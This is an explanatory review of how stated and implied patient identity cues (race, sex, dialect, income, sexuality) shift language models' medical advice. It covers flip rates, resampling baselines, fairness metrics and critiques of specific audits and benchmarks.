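# Demographic and identity-cue bias in medical advice from language models, with and without document retrieval

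## How identity enters a medical question and how its effect is measured

Identity-cue bias in medical advice is a change in a language model's recommendation caused by who the patient seems to be rather than by their illness. The cue may be a stated race or sex, or only a name, a dialect or a way of telling the story. In US studies, doctors show a similar bias, undertreating the pain of racial and ethnic minority patients relative to White patients, and language models learn medicine partly from text that the same health system produced.

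Many people ask chatbots for medical advice. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for health, including 25% who use them to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% who use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. According to OpenAI, its consumer tool ChatGPT Health had about 40 million users a day within weeks of its launch in January 2026 (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026).

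Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell an exam case in different voices and gave the versions to 11 open models. In the case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has grown irritable over eight months. He loses track of money, cannot find the names of common objects and has accused a customer of witchcraft, but he has no hallucinations. When the case was written in a clinician's prose, 8 of the 11 models chose the right diagnosis, Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. Only 2 did so when the man spoke for himself, worried about a copay that would take his week's profit and said "I ain't seeing things". Only 2 were right on another first-person version, which dwells on duty, family and prayer and in which he sees no "phantoms or spirits that are not there". In both first-person versions, 8 models chose Lewy body dementia, a disease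 for which visual hallucinations are a defining sign.

The diagnosis would therefore tend to differ depending on whether the doctor or the patient writes up the case. Besides the change in voice, the first-person accounts are longer and add details such as fasting or too much coffee. But missing facts cannot explain the worried shop owner's result, because his version ends with the complete original exam text.

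### Stated and implied cues

An identity cue is anything in the input that states or suggests who the patient is. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used both stated and implied cues on the same vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient's case). One version of a kidney-pain vignette opens with "a 38-year-old Black woman", which is a stated cue because it names the group. The other gives a name and an age, such as Lakisha Washington, 38, which is an implied cue because the model has to infer race and sex. Dialect, tone and storytelling are also implied cues.

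Developers train chat models to respond carefully to race, sex and similar attributes. An explicit label may trigger that caution when a name or a turn of phrase does not, so a model could pass a test that uses explicit labels and still respond unevenly to implied cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier dialogue and explicit descriptors. Its conclusions about bias depend on which cue the tester uses, so a result for names is weak evidence about dialect.

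Identity cues enter a medical question at several places, most obviously in the patient's own message. Its language, spelling and manner can suggest who the patient is, and sometimes the patient says so directly, as in "I'm a 60-year-old gay man".

Identity can also enter through earlier conversation. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed 8,011 real chats between 1,396 people and various chatbots before the same medical question and compared the answers. The researchers did not separate users who stated their identity in the chat from users whose way of writing only implied it, so the design measures a mixture of stated and implied cues. A chatbot's memory feature can have a similar effect by carrying a user's name or a description of the user into every later question.

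In a hospital, the identity cue is usually in the clinical note. Young and Matthews (2026) built the vignettes in *EQUITRIAGE* from a Boston hospital's emergency records. Each vignette begins with a line giving the patient's name, age and gender, followed by the complaint, vital signs and medications. The names are invented because the records contain none. Real notes may also record insurance or limited English. If the line with name, age and gender is deleted, the medication list or the phrasing of the complaint can still hint at those details.

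### When a difference is justified

Some advice should depend on identity. Abdominal pain calls for a pregnancy test in many women but not in men without a uterus. Only some patients can have ovarian or prostate cancer, and the same chest pain carries more risk at 70 than at 20.

It is harder to judge whether a difference in advice is justified when that depends on a fact about the user that the model has guessed, such as their location. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes a model that was given the same symptoms, which suggested raised pressure in the skull, in several languages. It recommended a doctor's appointment in Japanese and Hindi, but in English it recommended the emergency room 30% of the time. The Japanese answer suits someone in Tokyo, where a clinic is the normal first stop, but for a Japanese speaker in Chicago it fits the wrong health system.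 The user cannot tell this from the model's written reasoning, which describes the same clinical picture in every language and never mentions location.

Test designers mostly avoid this problem by choosing cases whose correct answer does not depend on identity. A physician checked each of Kearney and colleagues' symptom questions for this property. For their triage audit, Young and Matthews removed 4,577 obstetric visits from the pool of records and excluded another 22 sex-linked vignettes, such as testicular and ovarian complaints, from the paired comparison. There is no clinical justification for a systematic difference between groups on the remaining cases.

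Tests on the filtered cases measure whether a model responds to identity when it should not, but not whether it uses identity well when it matters. A model that ignored sex altogether would score perfectly on these cases but would be dangerous in a clinic.

### Answering with and without retrieved documents

A stand-alone model answers from its training alone, without retrieving any documents. *Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists the familiar weaknesses of this approach: the model's knowledge goes out of date, it covers specialist fields thinly, and it can produce made-up statements (hallucinations).

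Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the answer:

1. The user sends a question.
2. A retriever scores the passages in a stored collection against the question and selects the best matches.
3. The system places those passages beside the question in the model's input.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages, often with citations.

*Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2025) examined a medical system that drew on PubMed research abstracts, medical textbooks and Wikipedia, all cut into short snippets. The retriever passed on 15 snippets per question by default. Ji and colleagues tried two retrievers. BM25 scores a snippet by the words it shares with the question. Contriever converts the question and snippets into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar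 meanings, and picks the snippets nearest to the question.

Medicine has adopted RAG because clinicians need to know where a claim comes from. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) points to systems such as Almanac and Clinfo.ai, which fetch papers from PubMed and attach traceable citations to their answers. But *Position: Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that an answer can mislead even when every sentence is accurate, if it takes facts out of context, omits an important source or reinforces a misconception in the patient's question.

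In a RAG system, the retriever usually searches with the patient's own wording, so an identity cue can change which documents come back (a retrieval shift) before the model starts its answer. The cue also appears in the model's input, as it would without retrieval.

### Flip rate and resampling baseline

To measure the effect of a cue, an auditor writes each case in two versions that share the clinical facts and differ in the cue. Together they form a counterfactual pair. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes:

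flip rate = (pairs with different answers) ÷ (all pairs)

Audits vary in what they count as "different". The triage audit counts any move on a five-level urgency scale, while other audits count only changes in yes-or-no decisions. Closely related measures include the treatment shift rate.

A flip can happen for reasons that have nothing to do with identity, because language models normally choose their words with an element of chance. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, gave a model the same cardiac case twice, character for character. It recommended intensive care once and not the second time. The resampling baseline is the rate at which answers change when the auditor simply asks the identical question again. If a model recommends some action with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability

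2p(1 − p)

which is zero when the model always decides the same way and one half when it is evenly torn.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often models give conflicting answers, using 16 vignettes with six yes-or-no decisions each. Their main model did so in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled substances, a decision for which the prompt supplied no criteria. Across six models the baseline ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor explained the ranking, so an auditor cannot use one model's baseline for another. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls randomness) to zero eliminated the conflicts in three of the four models run locally. A model accessed over the internet still gave conflicting answers in 2.3% of comparisons at that setting.

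Nearly all the instability came from a minority of borderline cases. In 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, the main model gave the same answer all ten times. The same model will therefore have a higher flip rate on a test set with many borderline cases than on one with few, so flip rates from different studies are a poor basis for ranking models.

How should one read a flip rate against its baseline? Suppose the model recommends an action with probability p(A) for version A of a case and p(B) for version B. The expected flip rate, as Bellibatlu and colleagues derive it, is

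p(A)[1 − p(B)] + p(B)[1 − p(A)] = average of the two baselines + [p(A) − p(B)]²

An identity cue raises the expected flip rate above the baseline only by the square of its effect on the chance of a recommendation, so a small effect barely changes the flip rate. If a cue raises that chance from 50% to 60%, the expected flip rate rises from 49% (the average baseline) to 50%. A ten-point shift in care would matter a great deal across thousands of patients, but it adds only one point to the flip rate. A flip rate within the baseline therefore does not prove that the model is fair.

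Changing the patient's gender also changes the wording of the question, and models react to changes in wording alone. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of a model's answers to 919 medical exam vignettes. Rewording one sentence without changing the gender flipped 14.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In another part of the study, 14 of 24 effects of gender or style exceeded the model's own sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when compared with the effect of a paraphrase of similar length. The minimum control is therefore a baseline of repeated answers to the same question, and a paraphrase is a stricter one. A paraphrase may be too strict, because rewording a medical history can slightly alter its meaning and so inflate the baseline.

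### Group gap, demographic parity and equal opportunity

Flip rates compare answers pair by pair. A group gap compares averages:

group gap = |rate for group A − rate for group B|

The rate can be accuracy, or the frequency of a recommendation. Two criteria from the wider study of algorithmic fairness make this more precise. Write G for the patient's group, Ŷ = 1 when the model gives the outcome of interest, and Y = 1 when that outcome is in truth the right one. Demographic parity holds when

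P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

and equal opportunity holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In emergency triage, demographic parity means that the model rates the same share of women and men as urgent. Equal opportunity means that, among patients who really do need urgent care, the model rates the same share of each group as urgent.

The terms do not always refer to the same thing. In the triage audit, Young and Matthews set Ŷ = 1 when the model gives an urgent rating, whether or not it is correct. Ji and colleagues set Ŷ = 1 when the model answers correctly and Y = 1 when a question is "truly answerable", so their demographic parity is a gap in accuracy. A disparity of 0.05 would mean that one group gets urgent ratings five percentage points more often in the triage audit, but correct answers five percentage points more often in Ji and colleagues' study.

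In ordinary hospital data, a gap in recommendations between groups may reflect real differences in illness, and forcing the recommendations to match could then harm patients. Counterfactual pairs rule out that explanation because both groups have the same cases.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of 100 counterfactual pairs, the model answers both versions correctly in 60 pairs, only version A in 10, only version B in 10, and neither in 20.

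| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is 70% for both groups. The group gap and the demographic parity disparity, as Ji and colleagues define it, are both zero. Yet in 20 pairs the patient's identity seems to determine whether the answer is right. The flip rate could be higher, because on a multiple-choice test some of the 20 pairs that are wrong both times may contain two different wrong answers.

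A resampling baseline estimates how many of these changes are due to chance. Suppose that asking the identical question again changes correctness 15% of the time, averaged over the two versions. Chance alone would then produce about 15 of the 20 changed pairs, leaving 5 to explain. By the formula above, this excess of 0.05 is the average squared shift in the probability of a right answer, and its square root is about 0.22. The excess could come from a cue that moves the typical case by about 22 percentage points, up in some cases and down in others so that the average stays the same. It could equally come from a cue that completely reverses five cases and has no effect on the other 95.

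The result would also be consistent with no effect. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around an observed 20% runs from roughly 12% to 28%, which includes 15%. An auditor would need around 500 pairs for a good chance of distinguishing 20% from 15%.

The direction of the changes needs a separate check. If the 20 changed pairs had split 17 to 3 in favor of version A, the proportion of changed pairs would still be 20%, but accuracy would be 77% for version A and 63% for version B. McNemar's test measures how likely such a split would be if each changed pair were a fair coin toss. A split at least as lopsided as 17 to 3 would occur by chance about three times in a thousand, whereas a 10 to 10 split is no evidence of a one-sided effect. An even split can still hide harm, for instance if the model serves one group worse in heart cases and the other worse in psychiatric ones.

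Real audits show both patterns. In the triage study, Nemotron-3-Super changed its urgency level in 43.8% of gender-swapped pairs, but the shares of women and men it rated urgent differed by only 0.7 percentage points. Part of that contrast comes from the definitions, since any change of level counts as a flip but only a move across the line between levels 2 and 3 affects the gap. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped in only 12.0% of pairs, but it gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. DeepSeek is therefore the more troubling model for a hospital worried about missing emergencies in women. The study's resampling baseline was 0.4%, but Young and Matthews measured it on a different model, Gemini-3-Flash, so it is unknown how much of Nemotron's 43.8% is instability.

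### Harm in both directions

Many studies focus on reduced care, a change from a recommendation that gives more care (see a doctor, order a test) to one that gives less (manage at home). Too little care is a real danger. When Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health on 60 scenarios under 16 conditions that varied race, gender and other circumstances, the tool underrated the urgency of more than half the cases that physicians judged to be emergencies. But extra care can also harm patients. A needless trip to the emergency room costs money, takes hours, and may lead to tests and drugs with risks of their own, so a model that sends one group to hospital more often for the same minor complaint is not helping that group.

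Too little opioid medication leaves a patient in pain, and too much brings sedation and a risk of dependence, so bias in either direction can cause harm. The pain audit by Young and Matthews used 50 clinician-written cases in which the reference answer was always the low dose, together with six cases of their own. They ran 24 configurations of 17 models, with identity stated in some prompts and implied by a name in others. None of the 1,386 comparisons with the White male reference patient was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This is strong evidence that identity had little effect on ratings of pain severity, since every difference was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence is weaker for opioids, because the first part of the audit could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far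 more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the high dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

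## When race, gender, income or sexuality is stated

Early studies of stated cues tested whether models repeated false beliefs about race. In 2023 Omiye and colleagues showed that four commercial models repeated debunked race-based medicine, as *Same child, different risk* recounts. Anthropic's Claude even used incorrect race-based formulas for the kidney and lung function of Black patients, according to *AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 Zack and colleagues evaluated GPT-4 for racial and gender bias and reported disparities in its diagnostic recommendations. Developers have replaced these models several times since, so neither result is evidence about current systems.

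Later studies measure whether, and by how much, a model's clinical decisions change when a case states the patient's race, gender, income or sexuality.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published the largest early study in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real and half were synthetic. The models judged how urgent each case was, which tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether a mental health assessment was needed.

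The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ (summarized in UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*). They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients.

Omar and colleagues compared models' recommendations with two references, a baseline from physicians and each model's own answer to the same case with no identity stated, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). Secondary accounts have confused the two. The study's most quoted result is that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* gives this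 multiple relative to what was clinically indicated, but *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives it relative to other groups.

Comparing a model's referral rate for one group with doctors' rate can give a very different result from comparing it with the model's own rate for patients with no stated identity. Suppose doctors would order an assessment for 5% of patients, and a model recommends one for 20% of patients with no stated identity and 33% of gay patients. The model's rate for gay patients is 6.6 times the doctors' rate but only 1.65 times its rate for patients with no stated identity. Of the 28-percentage-point excess over the doctors' rate, 15 points come from a general tendency to over-refer and 13 from bias.

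*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, gives a clearer picture of the effect sizes. Its numbers differ from those of the published study because it used 500 synthetic cases, 23 groups and 432,000 responses. Across all nine models, describing a patient as Black, unhoused, Native American or transgender raised the share of urgent triage ratings by only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. For mental health assessments, the increase for bisexual, gay or lesbian, unhoused and transgender patients ranged from 2.5 to 32 points.

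Individual models differed just as much. Omar and colleagues computed each model's bias score as the average absolute difference between a group's result and the result with no identity stated. Scores on mental health ranged from 2.2% for gemma-2-9b to 25.0% for Qwen-2-72B, with GPT-4o at 22.2%. On triage, testing and treatment, no model scored above 2.4%.

Some of these small scores may be noise. Omar and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that they did not control for variation between runs, so they subtracted no resampling baseline. With a baseline of 8.7%, as for Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, the gap between two runs of 500 cases has a standard deviation of

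√(0.087 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. The average absolute gap would be about one point even if identity had no effect at all. The triage scores of 0.7% to 2.3% are not far above this. Pooling nine models reduces the noise, so the increase of 1.5 to 1.8 points in urgent ratings is probably not all chance, but it is small. Noise cannot plausibly explain a mental health score of 25%.

One of the preprint's examples is a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models did not recommend a mental health assessment when the case gave no identity, but recommended one when the case described the patient as bisexual, gay or lesbian, non-binary or transgender. Two physicians who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for an assessment.

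The word "heterosexual" had the same effect in this case and in three of the preprint's four other examples. Doctors rarely record the sexual orientation of someone with a sore back, so mentioning it may suggest that the writer thought it mattered. Mentioning orientation at all could therefore explain some of the difference from the unlabeled case. It cannot explain all of it, because "heterosexual" was not among the labels that significantly raised referrals across all cases.

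Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and unhoused people, and GPT-4o often gave this kind of reason for the extra referrals, adding that doctors tend to overlook these patients' needs. Omar and colleagues accept that prevalence may account for some of the pattern but consider the increase far too large for it to be the full explanation. They also challenged GPT-4o on 40 of its changed recommendations. The model had cited the patient's identity in 30 of them, and it withdrew 20 of those. It withdrew only 4 of the 10 in which it had not cited identity. This is weak evidence about the cause of the original answers, since chat models often back down when a user challenges them.

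### Later tests of the same decisions

The same split between triage and mental health appears in OpenEvidence, a much newer system that answers from the medical literature and that tens of thousands of US physicians use daily. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applies Omar and colleagues' benchmark to it. Across 100 emergency cases and 20 identity labels, OpenEvidence gave consistent advice on triage, testing and treatment. But it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about unhoused patients, compared with 9% when the case stated no identity. The rate was 22% to 24% for transgender patients and 47% for Black transgender women.

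Resampling alone could not plausibly produce a jump from 9% to 78%. It is less clear whether the jump is harmful, because homelessness is a real risk factor for mental illness and many clinicians would want to ask an unhoused patient about it. The difference between 9% and 47% for Black transgender women is harder to defend on those grounds, particularly when the figure for transgender patients in general is about half as high.

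The direction of the effect can also change, as single-specialty studies show. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 synthetic emergency cases of dizziness and gave 12 models 34 versions of each, ten times over, for 2,040,000 responses. The models referred Black transgender women for mental health care less often, by 12.2 percentage points, which is the reverse of the OpenEvidence result for the same group. The ten repeats make it unlikely that the difference is a chance effect of one run, so the complaint or the choice of models probably matters. An auditor should not assume that a group that gets too many referrals in one clinic will get too many in another.

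Bias also appears in Chinese models, although the relevant categories differ. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* covers three popular ones, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie. Sex, ethnicity, income and health insurance influenced their output most, while education mattered less often. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication.

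### The null result for ChatGPT Health

These studies mostly address clinicians' decisions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that ChatGPT Health gives directly to patients and found no statistically significant effect of race or gender.

They began the test two days after the tool's launch. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms and history only and another that added findings such as lab results and vital signs, which made 60 vignettes. Every vignette then appeared under 16 conditions, one for each combination of four yes-or-no factors:

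- the patient is Black, or the message does not mention race
- the patient is a woman or a man
- a relative or friend plays down the symptoms, or nobody does
- the patient faces a barrier to getting care, or does not

The test produced 960 responses. In each one, the tool had to choose one of four levels of care: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency room. Three physicians had set the correct answers beforehand. Half of the vignettes were clear cases with one correct level, and half were edge cases in which two neighboring levels were acceptable.

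Ramaswamy and colleagues counted under-triage, meaning ratings that were not urgent enough, in the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours. In the edge cases, they counted shifts, meaning any answer that differed from the tool's answer under the reference condition.

| Factor present | Under-triage, clear urgent cases | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Shifts, edge cases | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
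|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is Black | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) | 9.6% → 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27 to 1.36) |
| Patient is a woman | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) | 7.5% → 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63 to 3.06) |
| Symptoms played down | 17.9% → 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07 to 1.30) | 3.3% → 13.3% | 11.69 (3.74 to 36.57) |
| Barrier to care | 17.0% → 14.3% | 0.51 (0.13 to 1.95) | 7.1% → 9.6% | 1.63 (0.73 to 3.64) |

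The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds with and without a factor. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The intervals for race and gender include 1, so the data are compatible with no bias, but they are also compatible with a large bias. If the tool would under-triage a borderline patient half the time when the message did not mention race, an odds ratio of 7.53 would raise that chance to 88% for a Black patient, and an odds ratio of 0.51 would lower it to 34%.

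The interval is this wide because under-triage was rare and came mostly from one scenario. The race comparison covers 224 responses. The tool under-triaged 35 of them, 16 with race unmentioned and 19 with a Black patient. (The gender comparison happens to have the same counts.) Of those 35, 28 concerned a 36-year-old with a worsening asthma attack. The tool got that scenario wrong in 28 of 32 responses whoever the patient was, which left almost no room for race to increase the errors. Most of the other urgent vignettes had no errors, so in effect the test could detect racial bias in only a handful of responses.

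The reported odds ratio of 1.96 looks large next to a raw difference of 2.7 percentage points because the statistical model compares answers within the same vignette, and few vignettes had mixed answers. The uncertainty in the odds ratio corresponds very roughly to a range from 3 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 8 points more. At 8 points more, the tool would miss urgent illness in Black patients over 50% more often.

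Ramaswamy and colleagues concede in their published reply to the journal's reviewers that the race estimate "does not exclude clinically meaningful under-triage of Black patients", and that its wide interval reflects sparse events rather than demonstrated equity. Yet in a revised passage of the paper, quoted in the same reply, they credit the tool with "resistance to sociodemographic biases", which the data for urgent cases do not support.

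Another weakness of the race comparison is that the prompt included the word "Black" for Black patients but gave no race for the patients counted as White. If any mention of race made the tool more cautious, that caution would offset a bias against Black patients, possibly completely. Including the word "White" for the other patients would have separated the two effects.

The edge cases give stronger evidence that identity had little influence. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they had no resampling baseline. But when nobody played down the symptoms, the tool's answer shifted in only 8 of 240 responses, so chance, race, gender and barriers to care together caused at most those 8 shifts. The upper limit of 1.36 for race also rules out an effect close in size to that of a relative's reassurance.

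The effect of a relative's reassuring remark (odds ratio 11.69) has attracted more attention than the null result, but it also has limits. It appeared only in edge cases, where both triage levels were medically acceptable. In clear cases, the remark was associated with slightly less under-triage. The 40 shifts in edge cases, counted with and without the remark, were split almost evenly, with 21 toward less urgent care and 19 toward more. The odds ratio can't be directly compared with the one for Black patients, because the two measure different outcomes in different cases.

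One of the journal's reviewers objected more broadly that if the 16 variations barely affect the answers, the 960 tests are not really separate and the effective sample size is closer to the number of vignettes. The same reviewer pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and all 128 of the tool's responses were correct. That is reassuring about obvious emergencies, but it adds no evidence about race, because accuracy can't differ between groups when every answer is correct.

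This null result is more consistent with Omar and colleagues' findings than the headlines suggest. ChatGPT Health was asked only to choose a level of urgency, and the earlier models' urgency ratings also differed by just a point or two between groups. The preprint's effect went in the opposite direction, with Black patients rated slightly more urgent. The test did not cover mental health assessments or include unhoused, gay or transgender patients.

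### Changed answers on exam questions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested stated cues with 150 medical licensing questions, which have a single correct answer and are easy to score in bulk. Six models answered each question in its original form and again with each of six prefixes, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The prefixes covered men and women who were White, Black or Hispanic. Adding a prefix changed the answer in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, a flip rate of 20.3%.

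MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, changed 16.0% of its answers, while OpenBioLLM 8B changed 59.3%. MedGemma was also more accurate, answering 87.1% of the questions correctly compared with 55.0% for OpenBioLLM. This pattern is consistent with uncertainty causing many of the changes.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and did not subtract a resampling baseline, though they could have calculated one because they ran each question ten times. The flip rate of 20.3% is therefore not a measure of demographic bias. MedGemma's rate of 16.0% is close to the 14.1% that Yang and colleagues got from paraphrasing alone.

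The prefix also made many questions contradictory. It gave the patient's age as 45 unless the code recognized an age in the question's opening words, and it stayed in place even when the question described someone else. One version of a question about double vision introduced a 45-year-old White man and then continued with "a 25-year-old woman comes to the physician." On this question, MedGemma changed its answer for four of the six prefixes, those describing the White man and all three women. This pattern is at least as consistent with confusion as with any stereotype.

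Even the overall figure is uncertain. Each model contributed 900 comparisons, so the total flip rate should equal the average of the six models' rates. That average is 36%, which would mean about 1,940 changed answers, not 1,097. Either the two sets of figures use different denominators or one of them is wrong. The study does show that an irrelevant opening sentence can change many of a weak model's answers, but not how much of the effect depends on race or sex.

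Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, ran a better-controlled experiment on sexual orientation and religion. They took 2,364 exam questions about adult patients and inserted one sentence just before the final question of each, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Muslim". They also tested "The patient identifies as heterosexual", which serves as a control because it matches the homosexual version in length, position, grammar and topic.

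The control is necessary because almost any added sentence lowered the models' accuracy. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions and the change in percentage points from adding each sentence.

| Model and format | Original accuracy | "Heterosexual" | "Homosexual" | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, multiple choice | 89.21% | −0.80 | −1.35 | −0.55 |
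| Llama-3.1-70B, multiple choice | 84.31% | −1.74 | −2.92 | −1.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, multiple choice | 78.43% | −1.40 | −3.05 | −1.65 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B, multiple choice | 77.44% | −2.65 | −7.21 | −4.56 |
| GPT-5.1, open-ended | 69.25% | −0.64 | −3.81 | −3.17 |

The "homosexual" sentence lowered performance more than the "heterosexual" one in all nine models, though the median difference was only about one percentage point. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model specialized for medicine, was affected most, so medical training evidently does not guarantee protection.

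GPT-5.1 did much worse when Testoni and Calixto removed the answer options and asked for free-text answers. In one case, a patient's kidney failure was caused by cirrhosis. With the added sentence, GPT-5.1 instead attributed it to HIV-related kidney disease, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high. A list of four options may hide such errors because the stereotyped answer is often not on it. The open-ended result is more relevant to chatbots because patients don't supply answer options.

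The evidence on religion is weaker than the paper suggests. The "Catholic", "Muslim" and "atheist" sentences lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 0.84, 0.63 and 0.67 points, about as much as the control sentence, "heterosexual". OpenBioLLM-70B lost less accuracy with each of the three religious sentences than with the control.

Testoni and Calixto also argue that combined identities cause extra harm, but this holds for only some models. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 5.58 points when the patient was both homosexual and Catholic, more than the 3.47-point sum of the two separate effects. OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5.1 lost less with the combination than with "homosexual" alone.

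The study's other subject is confidence. A hospital might let a model's answer through when the model is confident and send the case to a clinician when it is not, which works only if confidence tracks accuracy. Testoni and Calixto drew ten answers to each question and computed

confidence = 1 − H ÷ log 4, with H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the ten answers that chose option k. Confidence is 1 if all ten answers agree and 0 if they are spread evenly over the four options. They then computed the Brier score, the average of (confidence − correctness)², in which correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

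The "homosexual" sentence raised the Brier score by 29.3% for Llama-3.1-70B and 32.0% for OpenBioLLM-70B, compared with about 13.5% for both models after "heterosexual". The scores themselves were small, so Llama's increase was only from 0.08 to about 0.10. GPT-4.1-mini is more worrying for a hospital because its accuracy fell by 3.05 points while its confidence fell by only 0.13. A rule that relies on confidence would not have caught the additional errors.

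Testoni and Calixto did not subtract a resampling baseline, but they had less need for one than Deb Purkayastha and colleagues. Random flips inflate a flip rate but mostly cancel out in a comparison of average accuracy, and a significance test can account for the sampling error that remains. The difference in accuracy between "homosexual" and "heterosexual" was significant for several models, including OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that some of this difference might reflect real statistical links between sexual orientation and certain diseases, so they do not regard deleting statements of sexual orientation from the input as a reliable fix.

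### Why benchmarks disagree

By these measures, a stated identity typically changes a good model's accuracy by a point or two. But on the FairMedQA benchmark (first called AMQA), Xiao and colleagues found gaps of more than ten points between Black and White patients in every model they tested. The way they wrote the questions explains the larger gaps.

An older benchmark, Counterfactual Patient Variations (CPV), which Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz introduced in 2024, changes a single attribute, for instance "male" to "female", and leaves the rest of the question alone. Xiao and colleagues wanted questions that would provoke bias more reliably. They started with 801 licensing questions whose answers do not depend on identity, removed all demographic details, and then had language models work on each one in stages:

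1. One model writes a description of a patient from a given group, with the aim of provoking bias.
2. A second model works the description into the question.
3. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, answers the new question. If its answer is the same as before, the first model gets feedback and tries again, up to two more times.

The benchmark has 4,806 variants, covering Black and White patients, women and men, and patients with low and high incomes. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, 13.3% of the descriptions of Black patients changed GPT-4o-mini's answer at the first attempt, and the second and third attempts added another 11.4% and 5.2%. The finished benchmark includes the variants that didn't change the answer as well as those that did.

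Xiao and colleagues ran the same two models that the CPV study had used and compared the accuracy gaps:

| Gap in accuracy | GPT-4-turbo, CPV | GPT-4-turbo, FairMedQA | GPT-4o, CPV | GPT-4o, FairMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.50 points | 16.85 points | 1.50 points | 14.11 points |
| White and Black patients | 1.07 points | 20.10 points | 4.23 points | 18.73 points |

The gap on FairMedQA is at least 12 points larger in every comparison. Among five other models, GPT-4.1 had the smallest gaps, at 14.9 points for race, 10.9 for gender and 13.2 for income. Qwen-Max had gaps of 25 to 29 points.

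CPV estimates the average effect of changing a label, while FairMedQA estimates how far a determined writer can distort a model's answers by using material about the patient's identity. The search for effective variants enlarges FairMedQA's result. GPT-4o-mini, which guided the search, had gaps of 32 to 43 points, wider than those of any other model. The variants are partly fitted to its weaknesses, although they clearly affect other models too.

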